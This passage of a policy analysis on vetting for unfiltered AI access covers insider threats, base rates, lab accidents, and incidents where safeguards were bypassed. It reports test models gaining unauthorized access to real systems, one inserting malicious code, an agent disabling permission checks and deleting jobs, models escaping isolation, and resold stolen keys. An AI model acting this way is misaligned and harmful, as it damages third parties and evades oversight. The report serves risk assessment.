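Some insiders steal for reasons other than money. GAO describes a technician in Arizona who stole three devices containing radioactive material from work in April 2019. According to a court filing, the technician planned to release the material at a nearby mall. Police arrested the technician after a two-hour standoff, before any material was released.

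In the Trenchant and ransomware cases too, people discovered the harm or theft before they identified the culprit. Williams had been selling exploits for about two years when the company learned of a leak, and he kept selling them into the following year. A trusted-access program should aim to detect misuse much sooner.

### Why rare insiders are hard to find

Even a fairly accurate test performs badly when the people it is meant to find are rare. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Academies review of lie-detector screening at US nuclear laboratories and other agencies, illustrates this with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also wrongly flag about 1,600 loyal employees, so only about one in 200 people who failed would be a spy.

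The calculation uses three numbers. Let *b* be the base rate of people who mean harm. Let *s* be the share of those people whom the test flags, and *f* the share of honest people whom it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged person means harm is then

*s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

In the polygraph example, *s* is 80%, *f* is 16% and *b* is one in 1,000, which gives 0.5%. The table shows the results of the same test for 10,000 people at other base rates.

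| Share who mean harm | Harmful people flagged | Honest people flagged | Harmful people per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 | 1,584 | 48 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 1,598 | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 1,600 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.008 | 1,600 | 0.005 |

As the number of harmful people falls toward zero, the number of honest people flagged hardly changes. An agency can require stronger signs of deception before it fails someone, but it then misses more spies. In the Academies' example of this approach, only about 40 loyal employees fail, but eight of the 10 spies pass. The committee concluded that the polygraph is not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in employee screening.

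False alarms can do serious damage. Before the FBI focused on Ivins, it spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill. The government later cleared him and paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

A flag can also lead to a second test instead of a refusal. Suppose that everyone who fails the first test takes another that is equally accurate and whose errors are independent of the first's. About six of the 10 spies would fail both tests, along with 256 loyal employees. About one in 40 of the people still under suspicion would be a spy, and an agency that takes the threat seriously could investigate them all. The improvement depends on the tests being independent. Two reviewers who read the same résumé will probably make the same mistakes.

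In the polygraph example, the share of spies falls from one in 1,000 among everyone tested to about one in 4,200 among those who pass. A test with many false alarms could therefore be worth using if a refusal does little harm to honest applicants. Losing access to a model is less serious than losing a career, but a program that turned away 16% of honest defenders would delay many of the repairs it is meant to speed up.

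In the earlier invented example, with one ill-intentioned person among 10,000 vetted users, total harm was 105 units, compared with 10 if the filters applied to everyone. A test that caught 80% of ill-intentioned people would cut the harm from vetted users from 100 units to 20. Those it caught would still face the public filters and cause 4 units of harm. The total would fall to about 29 units, still nearly three times the harm with filters for everyone. Nobody has a test that identifies bad intentions in software engineers or biologists with anything like this accuracy.

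### How much the rarity of known cases proves

Defenders of vetting can reasonably argue that a few notorious cases prove little, because if vetted people were often dangerous, there should have been more harm by now. About four million Americans hold security clearances or are eligible for them, and few are ever charged with betraying secrets. GAO reports 34 thefts and acts of sabotage or vandalism involving high-risk radioactive material in the United States between 1990 and 2022, about one a year, and outsiders may have committed some of them.

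Vetting may also be one reason the number is so low. Someone with a criminal record may not apply for a job that requires fingerprints. The National Academies accepted that even an inaccurate polygraph can deter people who believe in it, or lead them to confess. This deterrence is hard to measure, because undercover testers don't share these fears and nobody can count the people who stayed away.

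The same difficulty affects the other side of the argument, because nobody can count the insiders who are never caught. Anthrax deaths and locked hospital computers attract investigators, but a copied exploit may not, since the owner still has the original and the buyer has reason to keep quiet. Suppose an AI program with 10,000 users has no known case of misuse. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to three in 10,000 users could still be misusing it. If the developer would notice only a quarter of such cases, the upper limit rises to 12 in 10,000.

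The rarity of known cases is therefore good evidence that not many cleared people are waiting to do harm. It is much weaker evidence that the share is as low as one in a million, which it would have to be for vetting to add little risk in the earlier example. Cleared people in the past also had less capable tools. A malicious incident responder in 2023 had to rent ransomware from a gang, but someone with an unfiltered model might not need the gang.

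### Which AI program checks resemble the ones that failed

The security controls that applicants merely declare are the AI programs' checks most similar to the ones that failed. The sham company in 2007 certified what it would do at an office that didn't exist, and the one that succeeded in 2015 promised to build everything later. But Anthropic enforces some of its rules by technical means, so those rules depend less on the applicant's honesty.

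Documents from the applicant have a similar weakness. A small testing firm can support its application for Red Team Access with a redacted contract or test report. Redaction protects the client but may also remove the details a reviewer needs to confirm the document is genuine. The forged radioactive-materials licenses worked because sellers looked at the copy and didn't call the regulator. A client reference is more reliable if Anthropic contacts the client through an address it found itself.

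Registry checks are more reliable than documents, but a registered company can still be a sham. GAO's investigators incorporated their first two sham companies before applying for licenses, so both would have appeared in the state register. Anthropic requires small firms to have been registered for at least a year, which makes a sham company slower to set up. But a government could wait out the year or buy an established small firm.

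The individual identity check compares well with the checks that North Korean workers got through. An impostor using a stolen name can pass a background check, but matching a live selfie to a government ID helps show whether the applicant is the person named. Anthropic also accepts published accreditations and credits for finding flaws, which are hard to invent because the issuer can confirm them. These checks should stop casual impostors, and probably many serious ones.

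Officials who visited in person and asked unexpected questions did the most to expose GAO's sham companies. None of the AI programs lists such a step among its requirements. For a software company, a video call with the proposed team could serve the same purpose, but it would take reviewers' time. Anthropic already takes longer than its two-week target to review Red Team applications, and its two-day target for Defense applications leaves little room for a call.

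Sellers of radioactive material or DNA lose control of what they sell once it ships, but an AI developer can monitor how a customer uses the model and withdraw access, as long as it keeps the records and someone reviews them. Monitoring could expose a sham security firm that never seems to have any clients. It would be less likely to catch someone like Goldberg, whose job gave him good reasons to study ransomware every day.

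## Who actually reaches the unfiltered models

Vetting limits risk only if the people who end up using a model are the ones its developer approved. In April 2026, Anthropic's approved list for Claude Mythos Preview had roughly 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and other suppliers of critical infrastructure, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). That same month, a few unapproved contractors were using Mythos Preview through an API key they should not have had. About 50,000 other contractors had been able to talk to Claude models with the biology classifiers off, some of them for most of a year. Anthropic disclosed both failures that August in section 4 of its *Risk Report* (2026).

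### Contractors with the biology classifiers off

AI companies pay people to talk to their models and judge the answers, then train the models on those judgments. Anthropic hires most of these people through outside vendors. In May 2025 it released its first models protected by biology classifiers, and that same month it judged attackers unlikely to exploit exemptions from the classifiers. Until April 2026, the classifiers checked none of the conversations on the platforms where Anthropic collects this feedback. The Next Web reports that the contractors produced around 133 million exchanges in that time, and that the vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations.

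The cause was a single flag, meant only for internal use, that switched off blocking for requests from the feedback platforms. It also switched off logging of what the classifiers would have blocked, so no suspicious conversations reached a reviewer. If blocking and logging had been controlled separately, Anthropic would probably have noticed the problem early. Some contractors had the job of trying to get harmful answers, and their work would have filled the log with alerts about requests that had not been blocked.

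Anthropic relied on the vendors to vet these people. It has since conceded that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is the lower of its two weapons thresholds and concerns people with only basic technical training. Anthropic adds in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

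This group had 50,000 people, the same number as the leak in the earlier invented example. If one contractor in a million meant harm, there was about a 5% chance that the group included any such person. If one in 10,000 did, it would have included about five. Most people presumably took the work for the pay, which makes the lower figure more likely, but the vendors' checks do little to rule out the higher one.

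### What the search of the transcripts found

After discovering the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to flag harmful biological content in what the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about one for every 110,000 exchanges. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read all of the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might be dual-use and no clearly concerning misuse.

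This is more reassuring about the ordinary contractors than about the red-teamers, the group Anthropic thinks an attacker could have joined. Staff read only 30 of the red-teamers' 378 flagged transcripts. Even if all 30 were innocent, as many as 34 of the 378 might not have been, at the 95% confidence level. Reading the rest might not settle the question either, because a red-teamer's job is to ask what an attacker would ask, and the transcripts don't show what the person did with the answers.

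*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary for security professionals, points out that the search was also limited to transcripts that Anthropic had kept. The search covered only biology, so it can't show whether anyone misused the models in other ways. Neither account gives the share of harmful conversations that Sonnet 5 would have missed, which matters a great deal because the search found so few.

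Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It has long assumed that a would-be attacker needs sustained help over weeks or months. But many short conversations can add up to sustained help. The contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, and a patient contractor could have asked one useful question a day among hundreds of ordinary ones. thezvi objects that an attacker stuck on one specific problem might need only one good answer.

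A better reason to expect little harm is that the models were weaker. For most of the eleven months, contractors were using 2025 models, which gave novices no clear benefit in the laboratory trial and, by Anthropic's account, could not yet meaningfully help experts with dangerous biology. So the gap probably did little damage, but only because the models weren't yet capable enough, since the vetting and the classifiers contributed almost nothing.

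The discovery also led Anthropic to raise a rating from its first risk report, published in February 2026, nine months into the gap. Anthropic had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low. It has now changed that to low, and says the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It also now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. That is the right inference, since the February rating was wrong because nobody had listed this route to the models, and better evidence about the listed routes would not have corrected it.

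Outsiders have not checked Anthropic's account of the gap. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed a different part of the August report and worked only from Anthropic's internal version (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of the whole report but had not done so when the report came out.

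### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private group on the chat service Discord had been using it since the day of the announcement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was hosted, with help from information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a startup that supplies AI training data. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* adds that the group exploited accounts and API keys shared among penetration-testing vendors.

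The members apparently wanted to try unreleased models. They used Mythos Preview for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, according to PointGuard AI's *A Contractor's Keys Unlocked Anthropic's Restricted Mythos AI Preview*. Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating and had no evidence that its core systems were affected or that the activity extended beyond one vendor's environment.

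The August risk report describes an incident that sounds similar but differs in several details.

| | Press accounts, April 2026 | Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who got in | A small Discord group, including one person who worked for a contractor | A few contractors at data-labeling vendors |
| What failed | Control of vendors' shared accounts and keys, and the secrecy of the model's location | A data-collection platform with a flaw that exposed an API key |
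| Time with Mythos Preview | From April 7 until at least April 21 | About two weeks, within a longer period of access to other models |
| Place | A vendor's environment | A vendor's environment, not the production API |
| How Anthropic learned of it | Not stated | A tip from outside |

These accounts could describe one incident or two, but one seems more likely because the month, the two weeks, the contractors and the vendor environment all match. Contractors who found the flaw could have shared the key with friends on Discord, and journalists who relied on those friends could have described the method differently. But Anthropic's account, as reported, mentions neither Discord nor guessing, and the press accounts mention no flaw in a data-labeling platform. Two incidents would be worse than one, because two groups would have reached the same restricted model through vendors within weeks of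 its announcement.

The approved organizations don't seem to have been the source in either case. The access came through companies that worked for Anthropic, so careful vetting of Microsoft or Apple could not have prevented it. Both accounts suggest that Anthropic's monitoring did not catch the intruders, who had already had access for two weeks when the tip arrived. Anthropic then contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day.

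Mythos Preview ran without biology classifiers on this route. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the contractors are unlikely to have used it for weapons, and worries more about distillation, or training another model on its outputs. Anthropic treats roughly 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful distillation attack if the resulting model also improves on high-risk tasks. Someone with a working key could collect that many in two weeks by sending about 700 requests a day. Nobody has reported that the contractors did this. If someone did, revoking the key would not undo the new model's training, and the new model would lack Anthropic's safeguards.

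David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have gained access. No public evidence supports that, but if hobbyists could get in out of curiosity, a well-funded intelligence service would probably not have found it hard.

So far, the leak has not led to a wave of known misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people misused Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are less capable than Mythos. But the cases come from Anthropic's own monitoring, which would be least likely to catch people using an access route the company had overlooked.

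### Evaluators and Anthropic's own staff

Two further groups have permission to use unfiltered models outside trusted-access programs. The first is outside evaluators, who often need the safeguards off to measure what a model can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards in tests, gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. A setup mistake in a third party's test environment had given the models internet access. According to thezvi, the models had this unintended access in about 141,000 test runs, and Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old records.

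The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem in July 2026, although it had given the models internet access on purpose. It ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of the runs a model took action against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Both models had their cyber classifiers off. In the most serious case, a model tried to slip malicious code into someone else's open-source project. A government institute with real expertise would pass any reasonable vetting process, and its testers had not asked the model to attack anyone.

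Anthropic's own employees are the second group. In one incident in the August report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. Anthropic did not log this employee's AI use. Old instructions caused the agent to start more agents with their permission checks off, which people discovered after one of those agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the permission bypass, though its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee on such clusters.

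In all of these cases, as in the feedback gap, the people involved were outside the system Anthropic watched most closely. Jailbreakers, bounty hunters and paid testers constantly probe the classifiers on the public API, so they soon notice a flaw. Hardly anyone attacks an internal flag or a vendor's platform for a bounty. For this reason, thezvi suspects there is a good chance that someone who claims to have got past a company's classifiers went around them without a jailbreak.

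### The testers who shared Sora

Approved users can also give access away on purpose. In November 2024, a group of artists testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, put up a web page that let anyone use it. They were protesting what they called unpaid work for OpenAI's publicity, and complained that the company controlled what testers could publish. After about three hours, OpenAI suspended access for all of the few hundred artists it had invited to the program.

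Sora did not have the kind of dangerous capabilities this report is about, and the artists shared access to the model, not its weights. They also announced the leak, which made it easy to stop. A tester who sold access quietly might have gone unnoticed for much longer. But the artists had presumably joined in good faith, and their grievance grew out of the program itself, so no identity check at the start could have found it.

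The artists' publicity is also why outsiders know about the Sora leak. Anthropic published its failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps, but The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its safeguards. OpenAI and Google also use contractors to train their models. Their arrangements may be better than Anthropic's, or they may have the same gaps and either be unaware of them or not have disclosed them. The length of Anthropic's list of incidents is therefore a poor reason to rank it below the others.

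### How often thieves steal and resell access

The American telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study of data breaches, and the 2025 edition covered more than 12,000 confirmed cases. Attackers first got in with stolen credentials in 22% of them, more than by any other method. Third parties, such as suppliers, were involved in 30% of breaches, double the share a year earlier. The vendor route into Mythos Preview therefore fits a common pattern.

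These are shares of breaches, so they don't give the chance that a particular user will lose a credential. A rough estimate comes from 2023, when the security company Group-IB found that ChatGPT logins from about 101,000 infected devices had been offered for sale on criminal markets over a year. ChatGPT had somewhat more than 100 million users at the time, so the rate was around one in 1,000. The true rate could be higher, because Group-IB saw only the logins that reached the markets it watched. It could be lower for security professionals, who ought to be more careful than the average ChatGPT user.

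Suppose that 3,000 people at approved organizations can use an unfiltered model, and that each has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of having a login stolen. The chance that at least one login is stolen in a year is then 95%. If each person's risk is one-tenth as high, the chance is still 26%. The thief might not realize what the login gives access to, and additional login checks might stop the thief from using it.

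Thieves know that AI access is valuable. In 2024 the cloud-security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to run other people's AI models, apparently to sell the access. It estimated that this could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. The scientists in Anthropic's September cases also often reached Claude through resellers. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre listed illicitly resold model access among attackers' tools.

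The clearest documented case is a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Its members collected API keys that Microsoft's customers had exposed publicly and used them to access the customers' AI services. They weakened the services' safeguards and sold access to others, with instructions for producing forbidden images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft sued in December 2024 and seized a website the network relied on. Two months after suing, it named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

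Storm-2139's customers paid for content that the ordinary service refused to produce, although they wanted pornography, not weapons. This supports the earlier suspicion that people who seek out stolen access are more dangerous than a random sample of the public. The network also removed some of the safeguards itself, so the keys of customers without an exemption matter too.

Anthropic judged it extremely unlikely that attackers would hijack an exempt customer's AI agent by planting instructions in material the agent reads, and then use it to work on biological weapons. It reasoned that if the method worked reliably, people would already be using it to get free computing, and no large operation of that kind has appeared. The argument is reasonable, but the same reasoning suggests that attackers could get access with stolen keys, because large operations using stolen keys have appeared.

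### What the countermeasures would have stopped

The cyber programs at Anthropic and OpenAI now include several defenses against lost or shared access. Most of them were added after the incidents. The table gives a judgment of how much each would have helped if it had applied to the people involved.

| Measure | Feedback gap | Mythos Preview access | Sora leak | Storm-2139 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
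| API keys that expire within seven days | No | Might have shortened it | No | Yes, for older keys |
| Phishing-resistant login | No | Only against shared accounts | No | No |
| No API keys, or use only from approved networks | No | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Limits on seats | Would have shrunk it | Little | No | No |
| Monitoring across many requests | Yes, if the flag had not disabled it | Perhaps | Unnecessary | Probably |

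Short-lived keys work best against accidental leaks. Verizon found that when organizations exposed passwords and keys in public code repositories, they typically took 94 days to fix the problem. With a seven-day limit, a leaked key works for a week at most, and for three or four days on average if it leaks at a random point in its life. But a thief can still do a lot in three days, and the contractors who reached Mythos Preview might have been able to use the same flaw to fetch a new key each week.

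Phishing-resistant login, usually with a physical security key, stops someone who has only a password. It also makes casual account sharing harder, because the other person needs the device. It may fail if malware on the user's computer takes over an open session, and it does nothing about a stolen API key, which works without a login. Anthropic's rule that Red Team and Specialized customers must turn off API keys in its Console fills that gap, as does OpenAI's list of approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic's Defense tier, the one without a default limit on users, still allows keys.

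Seat limits reduce the number of people who can lose control of their access or abuse it. If each of 50 organizations had the Specialized tier's maximum of 25 users, 1,250 people would have access. If each person had a one-in-1,000 annual chance of a loss, the chance of at least one in a year would be 71%, compared with 95% for 3,000 people. At one in 10,000, the figures would be 12% and 26%. The reduction is useful, but the Console counts accounts and can't detect how many people use each one.

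Monitoring is the only measure in the table that could catch an insider who follows all the login rules, and it has the best evidence behind it. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen accounts and keys against the customers who owned them. It caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time, because each request looked harmless on its own. Anthropic uses this to argue for keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, which customers with zero data retention don't want.

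Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is Anthropic's attempt at a compromise. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it entered public beta in November. It looks for misuse spread over many requests, while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. For customers that would otherwise keep no records, this is a clear improvement, since anyone using a stolen key would leave a trail to follow. It is more doubtful as a defense against insiders, because Anthropic will have to make sure that an administrator who controls the cloud can't delete the records or dismiss the alerts. The product is too new for any public figures on how much misuse it catches.

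It would not have helped with the feedback gap or the Mythos Preview access, because neither involved a customer. Almost nothing in the trusted-access programs would have helped either. Anthropic wrote the programs' rules for organizations that apply, but its contractors got their access through a purchasing department and a vendor. To cover contractors, a developer would have to apply the same rules to everyone who can use a model with classifiers off, including people it doesn't think of as users.

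A developer could have found the feedback gap with a much simpler check. It can regularly send a harmless test request that the classifiers are set to block through each route to a model, and raise an alarm if an answer comes back. The first such test on the feedback platforms in May 2025 would have got an answer. The check works only for routes the developer knows about, so the developer needs a complete list, including routes that vendors and evaluators run.

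Better control of accounts may also push determined attackers to steal the model itself. Anthropic expects this, because each legitimate route it closes makes the weights more valuable to a thief. It protects the weights with measures such as two-person approval and limits on how fast data can leave its systems, but it designed this level of protection to stop criminal groups, activists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and governments with new attack methods are outside its scope, and Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet reliably stop them. Anyone who stole the weights would have permanent access to an unfiltered model, because Anthropic would have no account to close.

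## Accidents among trained and screened laboratory staff

A vetted user who is honest and keeps sole control of the account can still cause harm by mistake, and checks on identity and purpose do not by themselves prevent this. The longest record of such mistakes comes from high-containment biology laboratories, which work at the top two of four biosafety levels, with sealed rooms and filtered air. Their staff usually have years of training, and in the United States, those who handle select agents have also passed a security check.

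### How often accidents happen

Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched journals, accident databases and news reports. They found 309 infections, eight of them fatal, among people working or studying in laboratories. They also found 16 escapes of pathogens from containment, 12 of which reached the outside environment. Procedural errors led to 69% of the infections. That category covers rule-breaking, inadequate training and poor technique, so the figure doesn't show who was at fault.

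Half of the infections involved *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common food-poisoning bacterium. One US outbreak among students in teaching laboratories and staff in clinical laboratories accounted for 109 cases. Pathogens in the two most dangerous of four risk groups caused about 14% of the infections but 13 of the 16 escapes. Blacksell and colleagues suggest that strict rules limit how many people work with those pathogens. Journals and newspapers are also more likely to report an anthrax escape than a student's mild stomach illness.

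Nobody knows how many accidents these counts miss. Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, and a worker with a common infection may have caught it at home. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024, more than double the earlier total, although it covered only three more years. A 1951 study that surveyed about 5,000 American laboratories directly found 1,342 infections.

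US law requires laboratories to report accidents with select agents, so these accidents are better counted. At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organizations and 8,902 people approved for access. Registered organizations reported 83 releases that year, and unregistered laboratories reported another 190. The unregistered laboratories include clinical ones, which may discover a select agent in a patient's sample. A release can be a needlestick, a spill outside a safety cabinet or a failure of protective equipment. None of the 273 releases made anyone ill. Laboratories also reported nine losses, nearly all of them record-keeping errors, and no thefts.

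The security check barred 18 people from access to select agents in 2024. It could not have prevented the 83 releases, because the people who handle these agents at registered laboratories have already passed it.

*Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites 639 release reports in the United States from 2004 to 2010, of which 11 involved infections and none involved a death. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 exposure incidents affecting 132 people.

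| Record | Accidents | Compared with | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US registered organizations, 2024 | 83 releases | 230 organizations | 36 per 100 |
| The same | 69 people given medical follow-up | 8,902 approved people | 8 per 1,000 |
| United States, 2004–2010 | 11 infections | 10,639 approved people | 1.5 per 10,000 |
| Canada, 2024 | 71 exposure incidents | About 1,050 licences | 7 per 100 |

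The third row is the roughest because it uses the 2010 headcount for all seven years and some of the infections may have happened in unregistered laboratories. The US rate per organization is much higher than the Canadian rate per licence, partly because an American release can be a spill that exposes nobody. Reporting habits also affect the counts. American laboratories reported 193 releases in 2018, according to Judicial Watch's *Records reveal safety lapses violations at US labs*, and 158 in 2020, according to USDA (2022). The rise to 273 could be due to more accidents or more willingness to report them.

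The Federal Select Agent Program states that no laboratory worker has died since 2003 from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory. But *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* mentions an American researcher who died in 2009 after exposure at work to a weakened strain of plague bacteria. The rules exempt that strain because experts considered it safe, so the death doesn't count against the program's record. An undiagnosed illness had apparently made the researcher vulnerable to it.

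### SARS in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing

The SARS epidemic ended in July 2003. Over the next nine months, the virus infected workers at laboratories in three places, for three different reasons.

In August 2003, a graduate student in Singapore caught SARS while studying West Nile virus. The laboratory handled both viruses, and an outside panel concluded that SARS virus had contaminated the student's samples. The panel also criticized the laboratory's safety standards and record keeping. The student recovered, and none of the 84 contacts became infected.

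That December, a senior scientist at a military institute in Taiwan found spilled waste in a laboratory at the highest biosafety level. The scientist was in a hurry to leave for a conference, cleaned it up without the proper protection, and became ill after traveling to Singapore and back. Health officials had to trace 74 contacts, but again nobody else caught the disease.

The Beijing escape in the spring of 2004 was worse. Researchers at the national virology institute moved the virus to an ordinary laboratory after a treatment that was meant to kill it but had not killed all of it. Two young researchers fell ill, and one of them infected her mother, who died, and a nurse. Blacksell and colleagues list 747 exposures and 11 cases. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* counts four separate escapes from the same laboratory, which suggests that the problem was more than one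 person's mistake.

Blacksell and colleagues attribute all three episodes to procedural error, but only the Taiwanese scientist seems to have ignored a known precaution. The student in Singapore assumed a sample contained what its label said. In Beijing, staff could follow every rule of an ordinary laboratory and still catch SARS, because colleagues had wrongly declared the virus dead.

### Anthrax that was supposed to be dead

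In June 2014, staff at a bioterrorism laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wanted to find out whether a new instrument could identify dangerous bacteria faster. They treated anthrax with a method used on other bacteria, checked a sample for growth after a day, and saw none. They then sent the material to colleagues in laboratories with less protection. A week later, someone noticed bacteria growing on a plate left over from the check.

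CDC offered antibiotics to dozens of employees, and nobody fell ill. CDC later judged it extremely unlikely, though not impossible, that anyone had come into contact with live anthrax. After an inquiry, it blamed the lack of a written plan that senior staff had reviewed. A reviewer might have asked whether anyone had tested the method on anthrax, or why the team was using a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have done. CDC closed the laboratory and temporarily stopped sending material out of its high-containment laboratories.

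The US Army made a similar mistake for about a decade. Its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah irradiated anthrax spores to kill them, then shipped them to laboratories developing detectors and other defenses. In May 2015, a private laboratory in Maryland grew live bacteria from one of these samples. By July, the Defense Department had traced live samples to 86 laboratories, and later counts were higher. More than half of the batches still in storage at Dugway also contained live spores. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.

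Dugway tested only a small part of each batch before shipping it. If a batch contains ten live spores and a technician tests 5% of it, the chance that all ten are in the untested part is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Even a technician who carried out this test perfectly would therefore approve most such batches.

The Defense Department's review gives more reason to blame the procedures for the shipments than a failure to follow them, which is the lesson Blacksell and colleagues draw. The review found that staff had mostly followed their protocols, and that scientists did not know enough about how much radiation was needed or how to test for survivors. A later Army investigation did criticize individual managers for complacency, but Dugway would probably still have shipped live anthrax if everyone there had followed the procedures more closely.

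The recipients also took fewer precautions than they would have with live anthrax, because they trusted a respected government laboratory's certification that the samples were dead. A developer's approval could similarly make customers less careful if they assume that anything a vetted colleague produces has already been checked.

### The Lanzhou outbreak

In July and August 2019, a factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant while making an animal vaccine against brucellosis. In people, the disease causes fever and joint pain that can last for months, but it is rarely fatal. The disinfectant left live bacteria in the factory's waste gas, and the wind carried them to nearby streets and a veterinary research institute. Staff and students at the institute began testing positive in November. Blacksell and colleagues give the final count as 10,528 infections. The authorities withdrew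 the factory's licenses to make the vaccine.

Using an out-of-date product is a simple mistake, but it became a disaster because the factory repeated it for about four weeks and no check caught it. Outbreaks this large are very unusual, but smaller ones have happened. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) refers to 70 reported laboratory leaks that caused outbreaks among the wider public.

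Slips and faulty procedures need different remedies. A second person in the room might have stopped the Taiwanese scientist, and choosing experienced staff should make slips rarer. Experience helps less when a procedure is faulty but all the experienced staff trust it. The error at Dugway was discovered only when someone outside the organization tested what everyone else had assumed.

### How far the comparison with AI carries

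An AI accident usually needs at least one more step than a laboratory accident, because a model cannot infect its user and its answers have no effect until somebody acts on them. A vetted security tester might lose a laptop containing a working exploit, publish a demonstration before the software's owner has fixed the flaw, or aim an attack tool at the wrong company. A vetted biologist might act on wrong advice about how to make a sample safe. In the laboratory trial with novices, the models often supplied incorrect sequences and materials. A professional would catch some of those errors but might miss others, as the CDC scientists missed their own.

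People with security clearances have lost control of cyber tools without meaning any harm. Nghia Pho, who developed hacking tools at the US National Security Agency, took classified files home for years, hoping to get more work done and earn a better performance review. Pho's home computer ran antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and US officials reportedly believed that Russian hackers used the software to find the files. In 2018, a court sentenced Pho to five and a half years in prison. Prosecutors never alleged that Pho had tried to pass the files to anyone.

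Such losses are harder to repair than many laboratory accidents because information can be copied. Health officials in Singapore and Taiwan could find everyone the patients had met, but nobody can trace every copy of a published exploit. The software's owner can make the exploit much less useful by releasing a patch, but no remedy for a dangerous biological design works as quickly.

AI agents are the closest match to an escaping pathogen, because they can carry out a series of actions without anyone approving each one. The failure in Anthropic's three test incidents resembled the anthrax shipments. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about internet access. Anthropic told the models they had no access, and when the models came across real systems, they mostly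 treated those systems as part of the exercise.

The earliest incident happened in April 2026, but nobody noticed any of them until late July. In the most serious one, a model obtained passwords or similar secrets and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. It stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It has promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on its vendors, and acknowledges that checking the internet connections before the tests began would have helped.

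OpenAI's incident had a different cause. Its models were in an environment that really was isolated, but they escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and then broke into Hugging Face. Because bacteria don't search for ways out of containment, laboratory safety offers less guidance on this kind of escape.

Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public products would have blocked what the models did. Those safeguards were off in these tests, and some are also off for vetted users. Six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed reached other organizations' systems, or about one in 23,500. A security firm that ran 100 such tasks a day would complete 23,500 in about eight months. Its actual risk could be lower, because professional testers work from an agreed list of targets, or higher, because they often need internet access from the start.

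### The European inquiry

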